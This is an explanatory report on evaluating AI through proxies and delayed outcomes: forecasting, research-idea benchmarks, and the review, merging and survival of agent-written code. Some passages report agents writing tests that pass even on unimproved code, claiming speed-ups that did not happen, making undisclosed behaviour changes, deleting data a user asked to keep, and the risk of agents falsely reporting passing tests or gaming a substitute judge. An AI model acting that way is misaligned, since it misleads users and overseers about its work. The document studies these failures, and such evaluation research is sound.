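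A pilot with 21 companies is too small to show which scorer is best, but it can expose faults in a method. Manchuliantsau also tried dividing each company's plan into steps and multiplying the steps' chances of success. This gave an AUC of 0.333, worse than guessing. Each extra step lowers the product, so a plan with four steps at 0.8 each scores 0.41, while one with two steps at 0.7 each scores 0.49. Ambitious plans tend to have more steps, so they scored lower. Manchuliantsau, who is developing a commercial version of RouteCast, claims only that the procedure is feasible.

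### Errors in the answers

To check a proxy against events, someone also has to establish what happened, which forecasters call resolving a question. If the question is ambiguous or its source never publishes the figure needed to resolve it, the organisers annul it and nobody receives a score.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues used AI agents to write 1,499 questions about late 2025 and to resolve them in January 2026 (*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, 2026). Three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer. On the 131 questions where they disagreed, an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 gave a further opinion. The system annulled five questions.

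An expert then resolved a random sample of 100 questions by hand, taking 13 minutes each on average, and found that the system had made four errors. Two answers were wrong, one in each direction, and the system had failed to annul two of the three questions that the expert annulled. If 3% of the whole set needed annulling, that would be about 45 questions, nine times as many as the system found.

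From this sample, Bosse and colleagues estimate that the system resolves 4.9% of questions wrongly (interval 1.6% to 9.8%) and that 3.9% of the questions need annulling (interval 1.1% to 8.4%). About 8% of the questions that people write for Metaculus need annulling, so the automatic questions may be at least as clear as human ones, though the interval for their annulment rate includes the Metaculus rate.

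The agents had most trouble establishing that something had not happened. One question asked whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents found no reports of this and answered incorrectly, because the additions were in a database their searches didn't reach. A lack of news is good evidence that a major event did not occur, but not that an obscure administrative decision was never made.

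Errors in resolving questions can matter when forecasters have similar scores. A forecast of 0.9 for an event that happens has a Brier score of 0.01, but 0.81 if the resolver wrongly records that the event did not happen. In the same study, Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.134 on the full set of questions and GPT-5 scored 0.149. Resolution errors affect both models, so they partly cancel in the comparison. But Gemini also did most of the resolving. If it tends to treat unreported events as not having happened, both when it forecasts and when it resolves, its score will overstate its accuracy.

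### AI forecasters on live questions

Live questions avoid leakage because nobody knows the answer yet. Metaculus has run contests between bots and professional forecasters since 2024. In the latest results, which Wilson (2026) reported on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question. The difference was far too small to be statistically significant. The professionals had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026.

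Individually, four of the ten professionals still scored higher than every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine the season before. Most bots were much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question.

A second comparison, on ForecastBench, is harder to interpret. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy. But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the AI systems had kept improving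 while the human results had not been updated. The institute had acknowledged that its estimate grows less reliable with time, and planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026. The Metaculus contest is better evidence on this point because people and bots forecast in the same season.

Forecasts can also be compared with the price on a prediction market, where people bet real or play money on events. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current price for its market questions, so anyone can match the market by copying it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested scored worse than the price they were given, and that none beat it after correcting for the number tested. The superforecasters came close, as did Cassi AI's system, which ranked above them on these questions. A high rank on market questions may therefore reflect how closely a forecaster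 follows the price.

Some agents have beaten market prices on other questions. *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (Cao, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on questions that resolved in April and May 2026. In its method, the agent calculates a starting probability from data, then adjusts the odds for each piece of news that the calculation leaves out. If the starting probability is 0.4, the odds are 0.4/0.6, or 0.67. News that multiplies the odds by 1.5 raises them to 1, which is a probability of 0.5. With GPT-5.4, the method had a Brier score of 0.123 on Polymarket, against 0.149 for the market prices, and 0.087 on Kalshi, against 0.106. The advantage on Polymarket came from stocks and cryptocurrencies, where past prices provide plenty of data for the calculation. On sports, the agent (0.252) was barely ahead of the market (0.254).

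## Research ideas judged before they are tried

A research idea produces a result only if someone spends weeks or months carrying it out, so funders and supervisors must choose ideas by how promising they look. AI agents can now propose more ideas than people have time to try, which makes the choice matter more.

An evaluator can measure a research idea's success at several points. Experts can rate its promise within an hour. An experiment may take a few months to show whether the method works. Peer reviewers then judge the finished paper, and any influence on later research takes years to appear. Each measurement is a proxy for later ones, but an idea can do well on one and badly on the next.

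### Forty-three ideas before and after the work

*The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) compared experts' ratings of research ideas with the results other researchers got when they carried the ideas out. In an earlier study, the same group had experts rate ideas for new ways of prompting language models, some written by researchers and the rest by an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts did not know which were which and preferred the AI ideas.

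The new study randomly assigned 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ones to 43 researchers, one each. The researchers had three months to try out their ideas, worked an average of 103 hours, and each wrote a short paper on the results. Then 58 experts wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The table gives the average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

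| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The overall score fell by 1.98 points for AI ideas and 0.63 points for human ones. AI ideas also fell significantly more on novelty, excitement and effectiveness, scores that hardly moved for human ideas. Reviewers probably hold a finished paper to a stricter overall standard than a proposal, which would explain why the human ideas' overall score still fell and would have lowered the AI ideas' score too. The 1.35-point difference between the two falls is therefore a better measure than the full 1.98 points of how much the first group of experts had overrated the AI ideas.

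After the ideas were tried, AI ideas scored lower than human ideas on every measure. This reversal is not statistically significant if each idea counts once. It is significant for every score except novelty if all 181 reviews count separately, but reviews of the same paper are not independent evidence.

Someone choosing which idea to fund needs a reliable ranking, and a ranking can stay the same even when the average score falls. Si and colleagues found only weak correlations between most of the scores given before and after the ideas were tried, and for AI ideas the correlation for excitement was moderately negative. With 24 AI ideas and only a few reviewers for each, these correlations are imprecise, but they give no reason to trust the early ratings to pick the best ideas.

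### What reviewers noticed only after execution

Reviewers of the proposals often assumed that the method would work. One wrote of an AI idea, "Assuming the experiments are successful and thorough, it would be a solid paper". Such a rating leaves out the chance of failure. Suppose an idea would make a paper worth 7 points if the method worked and 3 if it didn't, and the method has a one-in-four chance of working. The idea's expected score is (0.25 × 7) + (0.75 × 3), or 4, but a reviewer who assumes success will give it a 7.

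Once results were available, almost every reviewer considered them. One AI idea, a method for making a model's replies more empathetic, was little better than a basic prompt to be empathetic. Reviewers also began to point out missing comparisons with established methods, unusual metrics and high computing costs, and to question whether a method would work elsewhere. They could have raised some of these points when reviewing the proposals, but hardly ever did. Reviewers might catch more of these problems at the proposal stage if the rating form included questions about cost, comparisons and the probability that the method would work.

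The people carrying out the ideas could also have made them worse. To check this, Si and colleagues had them list every change they wanted to make, and allowed changes to the experiments but not to the proposed method. Human ideas had 2.9 changes on average and AI ideas 3.1. The reviewers rated both groups of projects about equally faithful to the original ideas, at 6.5 and 6.4 out of 10, and gave their code the same average score.

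For six AI ideas but no human ones, the researchers replaced proposed studies involving human participants with automatic evaluation to save time and money. One idea's plan to have native speakers judge the results had been a major reason for its high excitement score, and a reviewer of the finished paper complained that no people had judged them. When Si and colleagues left out all six ideas, the scores of AI ideas still fell significantly more than those of human ideas.

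This check makes it unlikely that changes explain the whole gap, but the two groups of projects still differed. The AI projects had 13 changes of metric across 24 ideas, compared with 5 across 19 for the human ones, and people working on human ideas spent about 20% more time on them. Another 23 researchers started a project but did not finish. One stopped because the idea was too vague to carry out, and the others gave personal reasons. If some of them actually lost interest because their idea was weak, the finished projects would be better than a fair sample.

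Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024 and has long been superseded, so the study cannot show how good AI research ideas are in late 2026. All the ideas also concerned prompting, which takes few resources to test. The finding about the reviewers is less dated, because experienced researchers clearly preferred a set of ideas that turned out no better than the alternative.

Newer models still differ from people in the kinds of ideas they propose. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares 11,683 ideas from published papers with proposals from nine models. The models received the titles and abstracts of a few earlier papers behind each published idea, then proposed ideas of their own. Depending on the model, between 47% and 64% of the proposals set out to connect separate lines of work, compared with 12% of the published ideas. A reviewer who reads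 one proposal at a time cannot notice this pattern. The comparison does not show that the models' ideas would work less well. The published ideas had also already passed a selection that the models' ideas had not.

### Agents' forecasts of their own experiments

*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) tested in October whether six recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, could predict the results of experiments they had designed better than anyone else could. Each model read seven new papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments for each, once working alone and once as a team of copies. For every experiment, the model registered a hypothesis and a threshold, such as a difference of five percentage points, and stated the probability that the result would pass the threshold. It also ranked the five by how worthwhile they were. Another agent then attempted all 415 experiments,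 including those ranked last, and produced results for 412.

A fresh copy of the same model, acting as an outside judge, made the same forecasts after seeing only the paper and the registered plans. The designing agents could also search the literature and read the paper's code, but this gave them no measurable advantage. Their average Brier score was 0.192, which was 0.006 better than the outside judges' score (95% interval from 0.021 better to 0.009 worse). Both designers and judges had some predictive skill, since forecasting every experiment from the pass rate on the other papers would have scored 0.240. The average forecast of all six models acting as judges scored 0.179.

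The result may mean that agents learn little of use while designing an experiment. The study's design may also partly explain it, as Kanke acknowledges, because each plan had to be complete enough for a separate agent to carry out. An outside reader can learn most of what the designer knows from a plan that detailed. Either way, an evaluator can get about as good a forecast from a model that did none of the preparation.

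Passing the threshold was an unreliable sign of a useful experiment. Four agents proposed the same experiment on one paper, and reviewers judged that all four results supported the hypothesis. Three agents had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol usually set stricter tests than the two large Claude models, and they passed 25% of their sound experiments, compared with 52% for the Claude models. Rewarding agents for passing would therefore teach them to set easy tests. Half of all the sound experiments that failed their threshold still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis.

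The agents were not clearly good at choosing among their experiments either. Their top choice matched the auditors' in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random pick, but always choosing the experiment the agent had written first did about as well. Agents tended to write down obvious follow-ups first and then rank them highly. The outside judges also favored obvious follow-ups, and their top choice was an original experiment less often than a random pick would have been. A laboratory that used such a judge to choose experiments would therefore run mostly obvious ones.

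Language models made all the judgements of value in *rTaste*, and they had seen the results. Two of the three auditors were models that also proposed experiments. The scoring of the forecasts is more reliable, because rerunning the code determined whether each result had passed.

### Matching experts' choices

For some research, no experiment could soon show how valuable it is. Work on AI safety often concerns systems that do not exist yet, so *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used the preferences of experienced researchers as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for safety research in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

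The benchmark consists of 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. A model has to pick the proposal that the researcher preferred. Claude Fable 5 did best, at 60%, and the other models all scored within the range that guessing could produce. To estimate human performance, Baig and colleagues used the scores of other researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that researcher. Their scores agreed with the researcher's preference 77% of the time.

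With 92 pairs, random guessing would score between 40% and 60% about 95 times in 100. The true range is wider, because the pairs draw on only 50 proposals and some appear in as many as ten pairs. Small differences between models therefore mean little, and even Fable 5's score is hard to tell apart from lucky guessing.

Some of the models' errors were systematic. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, despite instructions not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall score of 60% implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When the researchers hid the question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs. Some models also changed their stated probabilities by up to 25 points when the two proposals swapped places.

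The human figure needs just as much care, because it describes only the clearest cases. Researchers' preferences between proposals for the same question matched 53% of the time before discussion and 49% after it, which is no better than chance. Agreement was clear, at 68%, only for judgements that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, and these were fewer than a fifth of the total. Requiring a large difference in scores raised agreement further. Experts who had to choose between two ordinary proposals would do much worse than 77%.

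In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the researchers, unlike the models, had talked to each other. One of the benchmark's developers agreed it would be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion.

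A more basic difficulty is that nobody has carried out the proposals. The experts' preferences stand in for the value of the research, and in the study by Si and colleagues such preferences predicted results poorly. A model could judge proposals better than the experts and still get a low score. Suppose the experts prefer the better proposal in 65% of pairs, and a model picks it in 75%. The model agrees with the experts when both are right or both are wrong. If their errors are unrelated, this happens in (0.65 × 0.75) + (0.35 × 0.25), or 57.5%, of pairs. Other experts would match the labels more often than the model, because experts tend to make the same mistakes.

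This does not show that Fable 5 has better judgement than the researchers. A model that changes its forecast when the order changes has a fault, regardless of the experts' mistakes. But a score of 60% could reflect either poor judgement or good judgement that differs from the experts'. The benchmark is a better test of whether a model could stand in for a researcher's feedback, which is also how Baig and colleagues describe it.

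### Peer review, influence and credit

Even a positive experimental result may not establish an idea's value, because later work can overturn it. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) addresses this by giving agents data from 40 published studies, without the studies' conclusions, and having an LLM judge score the evidence for the agents' claims. Four agents running on the same model all scored about 60 out of 100. They earned roughly 35 of the 45 points for evidence that others can check, but only about 2 of the 15 for testing their claims with controls. Even a high score for controls would show only that the agent had tried to rule out other explanations, not that its claim was true.

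*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt 1,099 research proposals from papers submitted to the machine-learning conference ICLR and labelled each with the reviewers' soundness scores. Kanke notes that models judging these proposals were strongly biased toward approval. The comparison with reviewers is slightly unfair to the models, because the reviewers had read complete papers. Peer reviewers weigh the result together with the quality of the work and the writing, so a sound proposal may have lost marks because its experiments were run badly.

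The final reviewers in the study by Si and colleagues saw real results, but they judged a four-page paper by a researcher who had spent about a hundred hours on an idea that was not their own. Some of these researchers later developed their projects into papers for submission. An idea that failed in its first version could succeed after a year of changes, which the study was not designed to detect.

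Influence is even harder to measure. *TastyBench* (2025) used how quickly a paper gathers citations. Models that compared summaries of papers were bad at predicting which papers would gather citations faster, and the developers suspected that the measure itself was flawed. A paper may be cited because it comes from a famous laboratory or includes a convenient dataset, even if its main idea proves unproductive.

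Even with perfect records, an evaluator would have to decide how much of a later success to credit to one idea. An idea's influence is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it, and nobody can observe what would have happened. A successful method may draw on dozens of papers, and if one of them had never appeared, another team might have published the same idea a few months later. In *rTaste*, for example, all four of the larger models proposed the same experiment first for one paper, both when working alone and when working as a team, so removing any one of those eight proposals would have changed nothing.

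### Whether slow feedback limits AI judgement

Researchers often call the ability to pick worthwhile experiments "taste". According to *TastyBench*, taste matters for automating AI research because a model that picks the right experiments learns more from the same amount of computing. Developers do not seem to have handed this job to agents yet. Kanke cites an early 2026 assessment in which the evaluator METR found no evidence that any of four leading AI developers relied on agents to set research agendas.

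Some researchers expect models to remain weak at judging research ideas because the feedback is slow. Models have improved fastest on tasks where a program can quickly check the work, since training can then reward good work thousands of times. The value of a research direction may take years to become clear, and even peer review often fails to settle it. Developers could train on a faster substitute, such as an LLM judge or experts' preferences, but the model might learn only to score well on the substitute, as the agent in Choudhury's household game did.

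One reply is that models can improve even while all their research plans still fail. Suppose a usable plan has to meet 14 requirements, and plans from three successive generations of a model meet 4, 8 and 12 of them. A researcher who tries each model will reject every plan and may conclude that nothing has improved. If the fourth generation's plan meets all 14, the model will seem to have acquired the ability suddenly. A task can also look impossible to grade because every attempt so far has been too poor for a grader to tell better from worse.

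*TASTE* offers a partial test of this reply, because a model that chooses between two proposals does not have to clear such a bar. If judgement were improving steadily, scores should rise, and so far they have not clearly done so. But the benchmark is too small to reveal modest gains, and it measures agreement with experts. One sign that more than luck is involved is that Fable 5 scored 48% with little reasoning and 60% with the most. No other model tested improved as consistently with more reasoning.

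Another reply is that much of the feedback in AI research is fast. The median experiment in *rTaste* took 12 minutes to implement, and proposing and running five of them cost about $15 for an agent working alone. Developers could run thousands and train a model on the results. Si and colleagues suggest a similar model, which would learn from past results to estimate how well an untried idea will work. The models that Bansal and colleagues tested could often predict whether a change to a machine-learning program would help, so past results probably contain patterns that a model could learn.

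The disagreement is therefore largely about whether judgement learned from quick experiments carries over to questions that take a long time to answer. In the discussion of *TASTE*, its developer considered this uncertain, and argued that models would already be much stronger if training on one kind of hard-to-check task easily improved performance on others. Quick experiments also favour ideas that show their value quickly. A model trained on such experiments might become very good at choosing small improvements and learn to avoid directions that look bad for the first year.

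Slow feedback limits people as well. The experts in the study by Si and colleagues had published about a dozen papers each on average, yet experts like them still preferred the AI proposals. A model is useful if it chooses better than the people it would replace, and nobody has measured well how good those people are at choosing. Kanke proposes giving an agent and human researchers the same fixed budget, with the agent dividing its share among its own experiments and revising the plan after the first results. The experiments would show within days whether the agent or the researchers had spent the money better, at least on questions that a small experiment can answer.

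## Agent-written code after it passes its tests

Coding agents get faster feedback than agents that propose research, because a test suite can check a bug fix within minutes. But the software's owner wants code that keeps working for years and is affordable to maintain. By one old estimate, maintenance accounts for about 70% of software's total cost. After the tests, code faces two more checks before that long-term outcome is known. A maintainer, someone responsible for the project, decides whether to accept the code, and accepted code then either survives or gets removed. Evaluators use each check as a proxy for the next. Public software projects keep records of all three, so researchers can see how often a change that passes one check fails a later one.

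### From passing tests to passing review

Agents usually submit code as a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer can merge into the project or close. In March 2026 the evaluator METR reported that four maintainers from three projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) had reviewed 296 agent-written solutions to tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an agent had written each solution.

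The maintainers also reviewed 47 human fixes that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its work accepted would score 50%. Even after this adjustment, the agents' acceptance rate was 24.2 percentage points below their automated score. The agents had passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, so the gap equals nearly half of their apparent successes. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the contributions that pass.

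The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good code from agents as often as good code from people. Some of the rejected human fixes may have fallen short of standards that had risen since the original merge. METR also tried a looser criterion, counting a contribution as a success if the maintainer thought it was at least 80% of the way to being acceptable. The agents' scores were still about half their scores on the tests, so objections to final details do not explain the gap.

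Some rejections concerned style or the project's conventions, while others were for code that did not fix the bug or that broke something else. A badly styled fix may work now but be harder to maintain later, while one that leaves the bug in place has already failed. Code with both kinds of problem had passed the tests. Failing results were much more reliable than passing ones. Maintainers reviewed 31 contributions that had failed the tests, covering 27 reported bugs, and the tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of those bugs.

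METR does not claim that agents cannot pass review. Each agent had a single attempt, whereas a human developer normally reads the reviewer's comments and revises the code. An agent that could do the same might close much of the gap. The agents also date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the newest ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is far behind the models of late 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, meaning that models may have seen the tasks in training, and recommended the harder SWE-bench Pro instead.

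### What a merge records

In everyday projects, acceptance also depends on who is allowed to merge. *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 1,262 changes that six agents submitted to public projects to make software faster or less wasteful. Projects merged 57% of the changes they had decided on. The rate was 73% for OpenAI's Codex and 30% for Devin, an agent that works largely on its own. But Codex submits its work from the account of the person running it, and that person merged 81% of its accepted changes. Devin has its own account, so someone else has to accept its work.

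Operators often merged their own agent's work with little sign of review. They completed 209 of 306 such merges within an hour, and 97% of these fast merges had no written comment from a person. The owner of wavesurfer.js, an audio library, took four minutes to merge a change that was supposed to store frequency data for reuse. The new code checks a field that it never fills in, so it still recomputes the data each time.

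Qi and colleagues then tested whether merged fixes work as claimed. They took 30 fixes that had changed a test, rebuilt each program as it was before and after the fix, and ran the same operation on both versions at three workload sizes, 12 times per size. To count as successful, a fix had to cut the operation's resource use (usually running time) by a clear margin of at least 5% at the largest size, and match any figure the agent had claimed.

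| Result at the largest workload | Merged fixes |
|---|---|
| Delivered the improvement | 18 |
| Improved, but by less than claimed | 3 |
| No significant gain, or slower | 9 |

Fourteen of the 30 fixes also changed what the program does in ways their descriptions did not mention. One limits how often each client can call a service, but it lets a blocked client back in when more than 1,024 clients are active, a condition nobody had tested.

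The agents' tests would often have passed even if a fix had not made the code faster. In 17 of the 28 fixes where the comparison was possible, the tests also passed on the old, slow code. An agent working on another project, rsbuild, added a test requiring a function to process 100 file paths within 100 milliseconds. The old version took about 0.04 milliseconds, so the function could become 2,000 times slower and still pass.

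The 9 failures among the 30 fixes may overstate the usual rate, because the fixes are not a random sample. The researchers needed changes they could run without a network or database, which favours small ones whose gains easily vanish. The study also doesn't show whether maintainers choose well. Only 6 of 23 rejected fixes worked as claimed, but the researchers selected and measured those differently. The study does show that a maintainer can accept a fix that does not work. The same is probably true of ordinary bug fixes, since most of the agent-written tests that had looked successful also failed the hidden checks described earlier.

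A rejection is just as hard to interpret. In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) read 326 agent-written bug fixes that projects had closed without merging. The most common reason, at 22.1%, was that another contribution had already solved the problem, and another 9.2% were closed for inactivity. Only 15.3% were closed because the fix was wrong or incomplete, and 18.1% because tests failed.

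In crewAI, one of the projects that Qi and colleagues examined, the agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some text. No one approved the change, and Devin closed it after eight days. Four weeks later a human developer proposed deleting the same two lines, got approval in seven minutes and merged the change seven minutes after that. An evaluator who used merging as the outcome would record a failure for the agent and a success for the person.

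### Ninety days after the merge

When maintainers revert a change, meaning they undo it with a later one, they have at least noticed a reason to regret it. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Kraishan (2026) took 26,283 merged pull requests from December 2024 to July 2025 and followed each for 90 days to see whether it was reverted.

| Author | Merged pull requests | Reverted within 90 days |
|---|---|---|
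| OpenAI Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% |
| Humans | 3,035 | 11.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% |

Only Codex and Devin differed detectably from people. They differ from each other much more than most of the agents differ from people, so an average for "AI-written code" would hide most of the variation.

People choose which agent gets which job, and the jobs differ, so we can't conclude that switching from Devin to Codex would more than halve a project's reverts. The median pull request changed 63 lines for Codex and 495 for Claude Code. Suppose two agents are equally good, and projects revert 5% of their small changes and 15% of their large ones. An agent that gets 90% small jobs will have a revert rate of (0.9 × 5%) + (0.1 × 15%), or 6%. One that gets half small and half large jobs will have a rate of 10%. A project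 could separate skill from the effect of job assignment by giving agents similar jobs at random, but nobody did that here.

The human and agent pull requests also come from different sets of projects. Kraishan took the human pull requests from 810 projects that also used agents, but only 9,750 of the agents' pull requests came from those projects. At least 8,000 of the Codex merges in the table must therefore come from projects with no human pull requests in the comparison. If those projects rarely revert anything, Codex will look better than it is.

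Kraishan found reverts by searching for revert-style messages among later changes to the file that each pull request changed most. This search misses bad code that a maintainer rewrites without leaving such a message. It may also overcount, because a revert in a busy file could be undoing somebody else's work.

A fixed window treats every change alike and gives an answer within three months. After day 90, though, the evaluator knows only that nobody has reverted the change yet. If an agent makes an error while rewriting a company's year-end tax calculation in February, the change counts as a success because the company does not run that code until December. A window of any length can miss errors in code that people seldom use, and security flaws can stay hidden for years even in code that people use every day.

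Longer follow-up can also reveal differences that 90 days would miss. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked 854,139 lines of code for at least five months each, after people and agents had added them to 215 projects. In their original analysis, agents' lines were changed at a 17% lower rate than human lines in the same projects. There was almost no difference in the first 14 days. Over the first 90 days, agents' lines stayed unchanged for only 0.8 days longer on average, a difference that could be due to chance.

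Even the 17% depends on giving each pull request equal weight. When the researchers gave each line equal weight instead, a few enormous pull requests dominated the result and the difference was no longer significant. Copied third-party code also distorted the comparison, because it made up 34% of the human lines and a project tends to replace it all at once. Including it raised the share of human lines that had changed from 30% to 50%, which made the agents' code look far more durable.

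Rahman and colleagues therefore ran 88 versions of the analysis, each with a different combination of reasonable choices. For agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, the code lasted longer than human code in more versions than chance would explain. For Devin, the result depended on whether the analysis treated every line as independent evidence. When it did, 15 of the 22 versions that compared code across projects found that Devin's code changed sooner than human code. But one edit often alters hundreds of lines at once. When the researchers allowed for lines in the same project changing together, only 3 of the 22 still showed a difference, no more than random labels would produce.

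Survival is also ambiguous. Developers change code to add features as well as to repair it, and they may leave bad code alone because nobody uses it or dares to touch it. Some researchers have therefore counted only repairs. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, whose design Rahman's team re-ran, found that the odds of needing a repair within 30 days were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones. Such repairs were still uncommon, following 3.68% of the agents' pull requests, according to *Will It Survive?* (2026).

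Deciding automatically which changes are repairs introduces its own errors. In earlier work, Rahman and colleagues sorted code changes by keywords in the descriptions. One version of their program searched for "auth" as a sign of security work, but it also matched "Co-authored-by", a line that agents add to changes they help write. This made preventive work look much more common in agents' code than it was.

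### When output doubles and reverts do not

A company can follow its own code more closely than outsiders can follow a public project. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at an unnamed software firm whose technology chief had ordered merged pull requests per engineer to double. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as AI-authored. The share of pull requests that were reverts did not rise and may have fallen slightly.

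The flat revert rate is good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but the firm's way of catching faults changed over the same period. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a substantive human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review grew from about 19% to 84%. The flat revert rate could mean that the code was as good as before and the lost reviews had not been catching much, or that fewer people were reading the code and noticing its faults.

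The number of problems can grow even when their share stays steady. He and colleagues estimate that by April 2026 the use of AI had multiplied pull requests per developer by 1.8 and reverts by 1.4. Bug fixes had grown by a factor of 2.6, faster than pull requests overall. Without the firm's records of reported faults, the researchers could not tell whether developers were clearing a backlog of old bugs or repairing new ones. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence against the new-bug explanation, though it covers only a short period.

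The firm's monthly spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, or about $19 per pull request. That is little compared with an engineer's salary. But the code could still be a poor investment if people spend too much time understanding and changing it over the coming years, and none of these studies has followed agent-written code long enough to measure that time.

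### Objections and silence

The developer who asked for the work may notice a problem that doesn't show up as a revert in the code's history. Developers often talk to a coding agent over many turns, and a later message such as "no, revert it" shows what they thought of the agent's earlier work. An evaluator can use that message as delayed evidence by hiding it from a judge and testing whether the judge can predict the problem from the earlier turns.

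Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built a test called FeedbackTrace from 100 real programming sessions in which a user had objected to an important decision by the agent. They cut each record off just before the objection. In one example, the agent deletes saved data while cleaning up, although the user had asked to keep it. A language model acting as monitor reads the shortened record and has to point out the decision that the user should check. Human reviewers agreed on the right answer for 93 of the 100 sessions.

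None of the eight models tested scored above 0.52 out of 1 for identifying the decision, even when the researchers organised the record to make the relevant evidence easier to find. The standard is useful because it comes from the person who wanted the work done. But users can object only to what they notice, so a monitor gets no credit for flagging a serious problem the user overlooked.

Most user replies also contain no clear verdict. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from the team that develops Alibaba's Qwen language models, analysed 125,528 records of senior engineers at the company working with a coding assistant. An LLM judge labelled every reply that followed a piece of the assistant's work, rating 20.0% negative, 3.5% positive and 76.6% neutral. The team attributes this to satisfied users seldom giving praise and going straight to their next request. The judge was also told to choose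 "neutral" whenever it was unsure, which makes that group larger.

Counting neutral replies as approval can overstate an agent's success rate. Many of them probably come from satisfied users, but others come from users who have not run the code yet or who have repaired it themselves without comment. Suppose an agent completes 100 tasks, 30 of them with a fault, and its users object to 15 of those. Counting the other 85 tasks as successes gives a success rate of 85%, when the true rate is 70%. If the users check less carefully and object to only 5, the apparent rate rises to 95% although the agent's work is the same. An agent that falsely reports passing tests can raise its apparent rate in the same way, because its users have less reason to check the code.

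Objections also need some care, because users sometimes blame an agent for doing exactly what they asked. The Qwen team had its judge record separately whether each complaint was fair. The team then trained a model to favour the kind of work users had approved and avoid the kind they had rejected, without treating neutral replies as either. On the company's own set of coding tasks, this model had a success rate of 28.1%, compared with 14.8% for a model trained to imitate the same conversations regardless of the users' reactions. The clear reactions were therefore informative, even though most replies were neutral.

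An evaluator has to check a random sample of the cases where nobody reported a problem to learn whether no reports means no problems. At the hospital, a clinic confused by a new form may go back to the old one without telling anyone. Phoning a few of the clinics that have not complained would be a better check on the forms than counting complaints.
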